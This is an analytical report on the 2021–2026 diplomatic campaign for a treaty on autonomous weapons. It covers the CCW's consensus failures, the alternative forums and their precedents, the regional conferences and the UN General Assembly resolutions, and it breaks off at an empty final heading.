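# The campaign for an autonomous weapons treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 2021–2024, and its results

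## Why did the Geneva talks fail to open treaty negotiations in December 2021?

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy is a standard example. It is a loitering munition, in effect a small explosive drone, that circles over an area until its sensor detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. The crew choose the area and the type of target, but not the individual radar. The manufacturer describes the Harpy as fully autonomous, and Israel has exported it to five countries, including China and India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), a briefing for the US Congress.

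Campaigners call autonomous weapons "killer robots" and want a treaty that bans some of them and regulates the rest. After eight years of discussions at the United Nations in Geneva, governments could have opened treaty negotiations at a conference there in December 2021. They agreed to keep talking instead, and the campaigners urged them to negotiate a treaty elsewhere.

### What the campaign wanted

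Stop Killer Robots, also known as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of nongovernmental organisations. It had more than 185 members in 67 countries at the time of the conference, according to Human Rights Watch (2021). Human Rights Watch, an international organisation based in New York, co-founded the coalition and told a UN meeting in its *Statement on Commonalities* (2020) that it "coordinates" the campaign. Their accounts of what happened in Geneva therefore only weakly corroborate each other.

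Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) set out its treaty demands in a briefing paper with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The demands are based on "meaningful human control", roughly the idea that a person should understand and control each use of force well enough to answer for it. The treaty would ban systems that by their nature select and engage targets without such control, as well as autonomous systems that target people. All other autonomous weapons would stay legal, under rules to ensure meaningful human control over their use. A Harpy hunting radars would probably be regulated rather than banned, provided its operators kept enough control over where and when it struck.

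Governments have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The one above is close to the US Defense Department's. The United Kingdom has reserved the term for machines capable of human-level cognition, and China for indiscriminate lethal systems that have no human oversight and cannot be switched off. Such a system would already be illegal, according to analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service, so China gave up little when it endorsed a ban on using, but not developing, autonomous weapons.

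### A convention in which every state has a veto

The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted on 10 October 1980 and which entered into force in 1983, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. It is a framework treaty whose main text holds general provisions, while five separate protocols contain the prohibitions, each on one kind of weapon. The fourth, from 1995, banned blinding lasers pre-emptively, which makes it the campaign's favourite precedent inside the CCW. The fifth and most recent covers explosive remnants of war. States parties (the states that have joined the treaty) adopted it on 28 November 2003, as *A new protocol on explosive remnants of war* (2010) records. They had gone eighteen years without a new protocol when they met in December 2021.

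The CCW works by consensus, which in practice means that a decision passes only if none of its states parties, of which there were 125 at the end of 2021, objects. Davis and Maletta wrote in *Multilateral regulation of inhumane weapons and other conventional weapons of humanitarian concern*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that a small number of states had used the rule to veto or stall attempts to strengthen the CCW. A single objection could have stopped a protocol on autonomous weapons at any of several stages. Human Rights Watch explained that the most likely route began with a recommendation from the CCW's expert group. The Review Conference, which meets about every five years and sets the course of the CCW's work, would then adopt a negotiating mandate, and states would negotiate and adopt the text.

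The first Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons ran from 13 to 16 May 2014 and drew 87 nations, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014). Two more informal meetings followed. In 2017 a formal body open to all states parties, the Group of Governmental Experts, took over. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Compliance with the law requires some degree of interaction between human and machine, and states must consider the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons.

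The principles don't specify how much control a human must have, and the group could not agree on this. Most delegations in 2021 wanted to include the term "human control" in the group's recommendations, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that opposed it, Bruun reported in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. This chapter, also from the SIPRI yearbook, is the fullest account of that year's talks by someone outside the campaign.

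The group met for twenty days in 2021, more than in any earlier year. Its chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, tried to move in stages. States would put what they already agreed on into a political declaration, and the group would receive a new mandate to work towards an "instrument". Many delegations liked the broader mandate, but the United States worried that the word "instrument" prejudged the result in favour of a treaty, and Russia wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged. Delegations were converging on a "two-tier" approach that would prohibit some systems and regulate others. However, the only prohibition close to general acceptance covered weapons that are already unlawful because nobody could use them in compliance with humanitarian law.

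On 8 December, the last day of the talks, the substantive content was removed from the expert group's report. The chair reissued it as a summary on his own responsibility, and the group sent the Review Conference no recommendation on a future mandate. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) blamed a few states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. According to Bruun, many delegations singled out Russia. A later SIPRI account instead names India and Cuba as the main objectors to the draft text. Cuba was on record in favour of a treaty, so this account complicates the campaign's picture of military powers against everyone else.

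### Whether existing law is enough

The states that resisted a treaty had an interest in doing so, but they also argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In a statement to the expert group, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the US delegation called existing humanitarian law a "robust and coherent framework" and warned against codifying conclusions that new technology might soon make obsolete. Under that law, an attacker must distinguish combatants from civilians and must not launch an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. On this view, using a weapon that cannot meet those tests in a given setting is already a violation, and may be a crime, whatever the weapon's degree of autonomy.

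The second argument is that autonomy could spare civilians. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the expert group, makes this argument in the most detail. It covers munitions that destroy or disarm themselves, software that alerts commanders to civilians nearby, better estimates of an attack's effects, automated targeting, and defences that shoot down incoming rockets, giving troops time to think before firing back. One example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of US sorties over seven years until a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

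That is good evidence for precision, but much of it does not involve weapons that select their own targets. People chose the bridge and aimed the laser, and software that helps a commander see civilians does not select a target either. The paper's more relevant cases are weapons such as the CBU-105, a bomb whose submunitions find and strike armoured vehicles on their own, where the alternative is scattering unguided explosives over the same ground. Such cases suggest that a sweeping ban on autonomous functions could lead to more civilian deaths. They are weaker evidence against the campaign's proposal, which would have left many weapons aimed at vehicles legal under conditions.

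Russia made similar claims about accuracy and added that there was no proper legal precedent for banning an entire class of weapons in advance. The blinding-laser protocol weakens that argument, though blinding lasers were a far narrower class and had much less military value.

Human Rights Watch responded partly by doubting that a weapon programmed in advance could tell a fighter from a civilian, notice that a soldier is trying to surrender, or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The first two, it argued, can depend on tone of voice, body language and local custom, and the third takes human judgement. Better technology could overturn this argument, which makes it weaker than the one about accountability. A commander who could not predict or control what a weapon did would be hard to convict for it, however well the weapon performed on average. Humanitarian law also applies only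 in armed conflict and mostly regulates how weapons are used, so it does little to limit their use by police or an arms race to develop them.

Human Rights Watch's best reply was that all sides at the talks agreed that humanitarian law applied but disagreed about what it required. Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross held that compliance involves value judgements that nobody may delegate to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States answered that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that delegating some tasks might even improve compliance. If governments read the same rules so differently, one army may field a weapon that it considers lawful and another considers illegal. The Red Cross concluded that states needed to clarify and strengthen the law, and Human Rights Watch adopted that conclusion.

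This is a persuasive case for clarifying the law, but it does not fully justify the treaty the campaign wanted. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be a new rule, and France, the Netherlands and Switzerland, which did not oppose regulation, all questioned whether such limits were legally feasible. Disagreement about the law also does not by itself show that a treaty is the right remedy. Portugal proposed a compendium, a non-binding document setting out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and said that this would not prejudice a later treaty. Austria replied that academics and civil society had already done the work, and the Philippines called it a "distraction". They had reason to be wary, since several opponents of a treaty took up Portugal's idea as a way forward. The compendium's drafters would also have had to agree on what the law says, which was the original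 problem.

The United States proposed its own alternative to treaty negotiations, a "non-binding code of conduct". Its delegate Josh Dorosin told the expert group on 2 December that this was the best way forward, NDTV reported from an agency dispatch. It wanted states parties to spend the next two years working on the code. The proposal won little support, and Human Rights Watch argued that voluntary measures would make it easier for the weapons to come into widespread use.

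### The Sixth Review Conference, 13–17 December 2021

The conference, chaired by the French ambassador Yann Hwang, opened with no recommendation to adopt. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked it for "an ambitious plan". The president of the Red Cross called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with strict rules for the rest.

Closed-door consultations produced a compromise text by Thursday 16 December. *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (Acheson, 2021) records what delegates said in the session that followed. It is a partisan commentary, written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, a member of the campaign. Nearly every delegation that spoke regretted the text's lack of ambition. Austria said the argument that something was better than nothing was "not very convincing on this issue". Palestine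 argued that delay favoured weapons developers by giving them time to work before any rules existed. The US delegation replied that disappointment was not the same as failure, and that multilateralism meant continuing to work until consensus came.

The conference adopted the compromise the next day. Under the mandate, reproduced in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the group was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking into account the example of the CCW's existing protocols, and "other options related to the normative and operational framework" on these weapons. It would meet for ten days in 2022, half the previous year's total, although most delegations had preferred fifteen or twenty. The mandate did not instruct the group to negotiate anything. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity'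 to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) quotes a US representative who called it "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out.

Most accounts name Russia, India and the United States among the states that blocked a stronger outcome. Human Rights Watch had identified these three in its briefing paper as the most notable opponents of a new treaty. It added Israel to the "primary blockers" in its *General Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Sixth Review Conference*, and in its news release of 20 December it held the same four mainly responsible, along with "a handful of others". Kahn also lists the United Kingdom. A wider group, including Australia, France, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, warned in varying degrees against regulating too early.

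The size of the other camp is harder to establish. Human Rights Watch referred to a majority of countries but listed only 40 that had called for new law. Even if all 40 had been CCW members, they would have made up less than a third of the membership, and Egypt, Ghana, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were not members. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* put the number at 68, without saying how many were CCW members. There was a secure majority only if one counts joint statements by blocs such as the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members did not all press the point equally hard. Bruun does confirm that most delegations wanted a more ambitious mandate than they got. Sixteen states, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, jointly complained about the process, saying that those who invoke a veto should do so "responsibly and seldom".

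The consensus rule also prevented talks on incendiary weapons that week, when Russia and Cuba blocked an Irish proposal merely to hold informal consultations. This supports the campaign's complaint about the forum, because the CCW has had a protocol on incendiary weapons from the start and nobody could argue that the technology was too new to regulate.

The mandate still let states propose whatever they liked, and in 2022 eleven of them submitted a draft Protocol VI on autonomous weapons. The group discussed the draft alongside a non-binding instrument and the option of no further legal measures. At the end of July, the group recommended that it "intensify" its consideration of proposals.

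## What did the two organisations propose instead, and how strong was their case?

Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted governments to negotiate the treaty in a forum where no single state could block it. Klare reported in *Arms Control Today* that by 2019, after Russia had blocked an earlier move towards negotiations, supporters of a ban were already looking for options outside the CCW while continuing to work within it. Between December 2021 and November 2022, they moved from considering other forums to demanding one.

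### From a protocol to a new forum

On 1 December 2021, Human Rights Watch still put the CCW first. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, the briefing paper that set out its treaty demands, asked states to agree at the Review Conference on a mandate to negotiate a protocol or, "if that fails", to start negotiations elsewhere as soon as possible. Human Rights Watch already thought failure likely, and the last part of the paper compared other forums. When the conference agreed only to more talks, Stop Killer Robots wrote that an external process "looks to be the only pathway forward". In Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021), arms director Steve Goose said that countries needed "to pursue a different avenue".

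The expert group met twice in 2022. The first session, from 7 to 11 March, opened less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Russian delegation blocked the start of formal business, arguing among other things that Western sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. After two days the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, turned the remaining three into an informal meeting. He agreed to the campaign's request to keep the webcast running, but Russia blocked that too, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022). The episode is good evidence of the consensus rule's effects, since the rule let a dispute over flights use up two of the year's ten meeting days. It shows little about Russia's views on autonomous weapons, because Russia's quarrel was over the war.

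The July session did deal with substance. Damico, the chair, had drafted conclusions on both prohibitions and regulations, and virtually all delegations worked on them constructively for four days, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022). At 17:15 on the Friday, after closed consultations with Russia and others, he presented a new draft without either section. Russia then refused any further change, even to the grammar, and demanded that civil society leave the room. Many states objected, including the United Kingdom and the United States, and Damico let the campaigners stay. The group accepted the report, without the two sections, at ten that night.

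Boulanin's independent account in the SIPRI yearbook agrees on the main points, though he adds that Cuba and, to some extent, India also criticised most of the text. He found that positions had moved closer during the year. Even the United States now accepted that its own proposal for non-binding good practices could coexist with the two-tier approach, but the US-led group still thought it was too early to discuss a treaty. If Russia had not objected, the expert group might well have adopted a useful report, but it is very unlikely that it would have recommended treaty negotiations.

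After July, Stop Killer Robots called the CCW "a failed forum". On 10 November, Human Rights Watch published *An Agenda for Action* (2022), written with the Harvard clinic. The report, whose first part is headed "Why the CCW Has Run Its Course", blames the consensus rule, the lack of a shared aim, the absence of deadlines and attempts to exclude civil society. Human Rights Watch presented it at the CCW's annual meeting the following week.

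### Two routes to a treaty

In a standalone process, one government invites others to negotiate outside the UN. Canada did this for landmines. In October 1996 it hosted a conference for states that had endorsed a draft declaration calling for a ban, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. States worked on the text at conferences in Vienna, Bonn, Johannesburg and Brussels. A state could take full part in the final negotiations in Oslo only if it signed another declaration committing it to conclude the treaty that year; otherwise it could only observe. Norway used the same method for cluster munitions, with a core group of seven governments that wrote the drafts and revised them after each conference. This meant negotiators didn't have to carry every rival wording forward in brackets, as is usual at the UN.

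The General Assembly route depends on winning votes in the Assembly. States took this route to the nuclear weapons ban. Norway, Mexico and Austria first hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and 127 states signed a pledge to work for a ban. In 2015 the Assembly set up a working group, which recommended a treaty. In 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene a negotiating conference, which met in New York for four weeks in 2017.

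A standalone process is faster than one in the UN General Assembly, and it treats nongovernmental organisations almost as the equals of governments. At the Assembly's nuclear talks, campaigners and the Red Cross had no access to the closed meetings that settled the final text. But nearly every state is a member of the Assembly, which gives its process more authority and makes the result harder for opponents to dismiss. In December 2021 Human Rights Watch leaned towards a standalone process as possibly "the most inclusive and efficient alternative", but a year later it left the choice open.

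Governments have tended to prefer the UN. For the SIPRI study *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) held confidential interviews with officials from every UN regional group. The officials generally thought a process outside the UN was unlikely or undesirable until states had exhausted every option inside it.

A standalone process and the General Assembly also differ in who gets to vote, a point to which Human Rights Watch gave little weight. A standalone process can keep opponents out by requiring states to sign a declaration before they join the negotiations. The General Assembly cannot do this, and the nuclear talks went smoothly partly because the nuclear-armed states stayed away. Opponents of an autonomous weapons treaty might attend, and under a two-thirds rule they could block the provisions they disliked most with just over a third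 of the votes.

### Four conditions and three precedents

Human Rights Watch drew four conditions for success from the earlier treaties: a common purpose among the participants, decisions by vote, a clear and ambitious deadline, and the inclusion of civil society and many kinds of states.

| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
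| Launched by | Canada, October 1996 | Norway, late 2006 | General Assembly, December 2016 |
| Adopted | September 1997, without a vote | May 2008, by acclamation | July 2017, by 122 votes to 1 with 1 abstention |
| Time taken | 11 months | 15 months from the first conference | 7 months, after more than three years of preparation |
| States parties in late 2022 | 164 | 110 | 68 |
| Military powers outside | China, India, Russia, United States | China, India, Russia, United States | All nuclear-armed states |

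The speed of these negotiations is impressive compared with nine years of talks in Geneva. The case for voting is also good, although only the nuclear conference needed a vote. The Netherlands cast the only vote against the treaty there, which would have blocked it under a consensus rule. In Oslo in 1997, the United States tried and failed to add a geographic exception and loosen the definitions, whereas in the CCW it could have withheld consensus until other states accepted its demands.

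The four conditions are less convincing as an explanation of success. Human Rights Watch studied three processes that produced treaties and none that collapsed, so it could not show that the conditions distinguish successful processes from failed ones. Two of the conditions, common purpose and inclusivity, also conflict. The declarations that gave the landmine and cluster munition talks a common purpose did so by keeping dissenters out of the negotiations. "Inclusivity" here refers to the participation of many regions, affected countries and civil society more than to a range of opinion.

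Consensus does not always prevent a ban, either. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) recounts that the CCW banned blinding lasers after the United States went from opposing a ban to leading the support for it. Vetoes matter most when a major power wants the weapon. This supports Human Rights Watch's view that the CCW would not produce a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it raises the question of how much a treaty could achieve without the major powers that want these weapons.

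### A treaty without the major military powers

The states most likely to build autonomous weapons were also the least likely to join. Critics say a treaty without them would mainly bind states that do not need to be bound. Many of the officials Blanchard and Goussac interviewed thought an agreement needed these states' support to have any real effect. Others replied that a few powers with a poor record of respecting humanitarian law should not have an outsized say in developing it.

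Human Rights Watch answered that any state could take part in the new process and that some weapons producers probably would. More than half of the world's stockpilers of cluster munitions, and two-thirds of the producers and users, took part in the Norwegian process that led to the 2008 convention banning those weapons. Human Rights Watch also argued that if the great powers stayed away, the other states could write a stronger text, and that the treaty would stigmatise the weapons so that even states outside it became reluctant to use them. Its best example was the United States, which carried out only one cluster munition strike between the convention's adoption and the end of 2021.

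Adam Bower's research, cited by Rosert and Sauer, supports this. It concerns the landmine treaty's "social power", which leads even states outside the treaty to comply. Horowitz and Macdonald, who are sceptical about a ban on autonomous weapons, report in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (2017) that global landmine stockpiles fell from about 100 million in the 1990s to about 50 million. The evidence from the nuclear treaty is much thinner. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, in the World Politics Review article *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, thought it perhaps no coincidence that the five main nuclear powers had just declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". But Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same formula in 1985, long before the treaty.

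Horowitz and Macdonald doubted that the landmine experience would apply to autonomous weapons. By the 1990s most armies had newer ways of doing what mines did, so they lost little from a ban. Autonomous weapons might defend against swarms of missiles, react faster than people in air and naval combat, and keep working when radio links fail. A state that gave them up while its rival did not could be at a serious disadvantage. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that regulation is both necessary and feasible, but he too concedes that militaries will find these advantages hard to give up.

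The precedents looked stronger in 2022 than they do in 2026. Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine, and in 2023 the United States began sending its own stocks to Kyiv, which undercuts the campaign's best example of restraint by a state outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Lithuania voted in 2024 to leave that convention and left the following March. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty. Blanchard and Goussac note that all six governments cited their security. All six countries border Russia, which never joined either treaty.

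Much as the sceptics feared, countries that had accepted the ban for years gave it up when they felt threatened by a neighbour that had never accepted it. Some officials told Blanchard and Goussac that the same reasoning now makes restraints on autonomous weapons harder to support, because their states do not want to be more restricted than their adversaries.

The withdrawals do not show that the treaties were useless, since the great majority of members have stayed and a government would hardly bother to leave a treaty it thought meaningless. But this is evidence that treaties constrain their members, and the campaign's reply depended on their constraining states that had not joined. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, which co-wrote the 2022 report, has since adjusted its tone. Its *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to campaigning "in challenging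 times", urges campaigners to adapt their methods and intensify their efforts.

### Banning a function

Autonomy is a function, not a physical object like a landmine. Rosert and Sauer point out that engineers will soon be able to add it to almost any weapon, and that its degree can vary from one task to the next. An autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely piloted one. Campaigners could centre their appeals on the limbs that landmines tore off and the blindness that lasers would have caused, but autonomous weapons cause no characteristic injury.

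Horowitz and Macdonald expected defining autonomous weapons to cause more trouble than defining landmines had, when states agreed on a ban first and a definition later. Because the category is so broad, they expected governments to want to know what they were banning before agreeing to a ban. If the treaty is based on "meaningful human control", states will argue over what "meaningful" means instead.

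Human Rights Watch did not include this problem among the concerns it answered in 2022, but the treaty it wanted would partly solve it. The treaty would impose a general duty of human control, so its drafters would not have to list forbidden weapons. Rosert and Sauer had recommended such a duty and noted that the campaign was beginning to embrace it.

Verification is harder, and the difficulty also weakens the argument about stigma. Journalists and deminers can identify a landmine or the remains of a cluster bomb. If nobody outside an army can tell whether a person or software picked the target, others will struggle to shame that army for breaking the norm. Non-parties would therefore feel less pressure than they did over landmines, even if the public disliked autonomous weapons just as much.

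### Duplication, legitimacy and security

Some CCW members had told Human Rights Watch privately that they feared appearing to act in bad faith if they started a rival process while proposals were still under discussion in Geneva. Human Rights Watch replied that a treaty negotiated elsewhere would not stop work in the CCW. It also pointed out that the 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which leaves room for others. This deals with the legal point but not the practical problem that diplomats have limited time and money. The officials in the SIPRI study worried about duplicating work or producing contradictory texts.

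Human Rights Watch had a better answer to the charge that a treaty made outside the UN would lack legitimacy. The Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties in 2022, against 126 for the CCW. The cluster munitions convention had 110, fewer than the CCW but within the range of 96 to 119 for the CCW's protocols. The UN secretary-general is the depositary of both standalone treaties and convenes their meetings.

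Human Rights Watch had a weaker reply to states that value the CCW for balancing humanitarian aims against military needs. It assured them that supporters of a treaty also took security seriously, and listed the dangers of an arms race, proliferation and faster escalation. These dangers are real, but a defence ministry also wants to know which weapons it may keep, and the reply did not address that.

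### Who would lead

Carpenter thought that the failure of December 2021 would help the campaign. In her view, campaigners had used the CCW mainly to find sympathetic governments, get to know their diplomats and hear the counterarguments, rather than to persuade the states with a veto. Each veto gave the sympathetic governments another reason to move elsewhere. She was surprised only that the campaign had taken so long to reach this point, since the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had each left after one failed Review Conference. She attributed the delay to the pandemic, the difficulty of banning a weapon before it has harmed many people, and disagreement among activists over exactly what is wrong with it.

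The history of the earlier campaigns supports Carpenter's argument, but failure alone does not produce a treaty. She wrote that the campaign still needed a government with the commitment and money to host negotiations. She also predicted that governments would not hold their next meeting on the subject in Geneva, but they met there again in March 2022.

Rosert and Sauer had argued in 2020 that it was too early to leave the CCW, because only 30 of its members supported a ban and no state had come forward to champion one. They were friendly critics, as Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding organisation of the campaign. They suggested introducing majority voting in the CCW, which the convention does not rule out. But the states that relied on the veto would have had to accept losing it, and nothing they did in 2021 or 2022 suggests that they would have.

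By late 2022 a shortage of supporters was less of a problem for the campaign than the lack of a state to lead a separate process. Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 states in favour of new law, while only 25 had backed the declaration on cluster munitions at the end of the 2006 Review Conference, just before Norway started a process outside the CCW. According to *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022), a commentary by Article 36, a British member of the campaign, Norway joined Germany, the Netherlands and four other states in July 2022 in circulating a paper that promoted the CCW as the only appropriate forum. The United States did not support the proposal. Human Rights Watch addressed its recommendations that November to states in general and named none to take the lead.

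## What did the General Assembly and the regional conferences produce?

Austria came closest to taking the lead. On 21 October 2022, three weeks before Human Rights Watch published *An Agenda for Action*, Austria delivered a joint statement for 70 states in the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The group wanted UN members to "intensify consideration" of autonomous weapons and work on a framework to regulate them, "including through internationally agreed rules and limits" (quoted in Blanchard and Goussac). "Rules and limits" could mean a treaty or a code of conduct, and the phrase "where appropriate and necessary" let each government decide how much regulation it wanted. Austria gained broad support by asking states to commit to little, and it took the same approach to the resolutions that followed.

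### Six conferences in fourteen months

Between February 2023 and April 2024, six governments hosted conferences on autonomous weapons. The clearest demands for a treaty came from Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa.

Three regional conferences called for negotiations on a treaty but did not arrange any. Costa Rica hosted more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states on 23 and 24 February 2023. They adopted the Belén Communiqué, committing to promote the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. Trinidad and Tobago hosted the Caribbean Community on 5 and 6 September 2023, and its members issued a declaration in favour of a treaty. Sierra Leone hosted the West African bloc ECOWAS on 17 and 18 April 2024, and the governments there adopted a communiqué calling for a treaty.

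Luxembourg's conference, on 25 and 26 April 2023, produced no joint demand of this kind. Neither did the Philippines' meeting on Indo-Pacific perspectives, on 13 and 14 December. A joint demand would have been much harder to agree in the Indo-Pacific, because the region includes Australia, India, Japan and South Korea, all of which had resisted early regulation in Geneva.

Austria held the only global conference, in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. Delegations from 144 states attended, more than the CCW has members. Austria then issued a chair's summary, on its own responsibility, that committed to working urgently for a legal instrument. No other government had to sign it, so the conference produced nothing comparable to the pledge that states signed before they negotiated the nuclear weapons ban.

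Of the states that had held up the CCW talks, only Cuba belonged to one of the three regions where states demanded a treaty. Cuba also favoured a treaty but had objected to draft texts. The regional conferences therefore did little to overcome the veto in Geneva, though they would have mattered more in a forum that decided by vote.

Meanwhile, the United States promoted a voluntary alternative. In February 2023, a week before the Costa Rican conference, it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Only states that endorse the declaration can attend the follow-up meetings, which Blanchard and Goussac describe as focused on building capacity among like-minded governments.

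### A deadline of 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres could not start negotiations himself, but in his *New Agenda for Peace* of July 2023 he called on governments to conclude a treaty with prohibitions and regulations by 2026, as Stop Killer Robots reported. That October, he and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed for a treaty by the same deadline. The CCW's next Review Conference was also due in 2026.

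UN Secretary-General Guterres repeated the call in his report to the General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). According to Klare and Liang's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (2024), the report and its annexed submissions run to 179 pages and cover the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. Most of the report summarises those views "without prejudice to their individual positions", so it is not an agreed text. In his own conclusions, Guterres warned that "time is running out" and encouraged the Assembly to keep considering the subject alongside the CCW.

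The treaty he described would ban weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. The wording suggests that a weapon must meet both conditions to be banned, in which case the ban would cover only weapons that are already illegal to use. The campaign wanted more, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

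Governments did not meet the deadline. The UN and the Red Cross renewed their appeal in August 2026 (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). By November, Guterres was urging the Review Conference to move towards negotiating a treaty (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). The conference agreed on more talks and left open whether their result would be binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

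### What the Assembly asked for

On 22 December 2023, the Assembly adopted Resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2023), its first on autonomous weapons. In four operative paragraphs, the Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address the challenges these weapons raise, requested the Secretary-General's report, asked him to invite the views of civil society and industry as well, and put the subject on its agenda for the following year. The resolution does not contain the words "treaty" or "legally binding instrument". States were to address the problem "in particular through the Group of Governmental Experts", the CCW body that had failed to recommend negotiations.

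Russia opposed the resolution anyway. Its delegate told the First Committee that the text "seeks to undermine" what states had created under the CCW, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Little in the resolution supports that, but Russia may have objected because supporters could return each year and ask for more once the subject was on the Assembly's agenda.

They did so in resolution 79/62 of 2 December 2024, whose text is the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). This time the Assembly decided to hold two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to every UN member and to civil society. It also surrounded them with clauses protecting the CCW:

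- The consultations had to be "in full complementarity with" the expert group's mandate and support its fulfilment.
- They were to take place after a meeting of the expert group if possible, and the group's chair would come to brief delegates.
- The Assembly called on the expert group to finish its work "preferably by the end of 2025", a year before its deadline.
- It encouraged states outside the CCW to join the convention or attend the expert group as observers.

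The Assembly reaffirmed its own role in peace and security, and its "near universal membership and wide substantive scope". That wording would help anyone who later wanted to negotiate in New York. It also noted Guterres's calls for a treaty, which in diplomatic language means that it acknowledged them without endorsing them.

Human Rights Watch (2024) welcomed the consultations as "a new forum under UN auspices", a generous description of a two-day meeting with no power to make decisions. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* more candidly called the resolution a small step and blamed a few militarised states for narrowing it.

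A small group of mostly Western states regarded the CCW as the only place to discuss autonomous weapons. Officials told Blanchard and Goussac that the pro-treaty states appeared to have deliberately kept the resolution narrow to retain this group's support, while using meetings in New York to discuss a broader range of problems. The clauses about the CCW were thus partly meant to win Western votes.

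The Assembly's own role shrank in 2025, when its resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, provided for no further consultations and only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges". This disappointed the campaign, as Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* made clear. But the resolution was also the first to mention negotiations as a goal, calling on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Its drafters also updated their account of Guterres's position. He had called on states in 2024 to "urgently conclude negotiations" and in 2025 to "commence" them.

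The draft that the First Committee approved on 29 October 2026 went further and asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations" on an instrument, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Over four years the Assembly moved from asking for opinions to asking for negotiations, but it never proposed to hold them itself.

### Two days in New York

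The consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. The opening speakers included Guterres, Spoljaric and the First Committee's Costa Rican chair. According to the programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, delegates next discussed legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions in turn, then held a session on the regional conferences.

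About a third of UN members do not belong to the CCW, and the meeting gave them a chance to join the discussion. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, explained the convention to newcomers and invited them to Geneva. In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he said they were "most welcome" as observers, or "even better" as parties. Delegates in New York could also discuss human rights law, proliferation and accidental escalation, which the expert group had largely left aside because its mandate centres on humanitarian law.

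The meeting was useful education, but it did not go beyond the Assembly's aim of improving understanding. Human Rights Watch (2025) responded by urging countries to "go beyond simply stating their concerns" and begin treaty negotiations immediately. Six months later the Assembly let the consultations lapse.

### The votes

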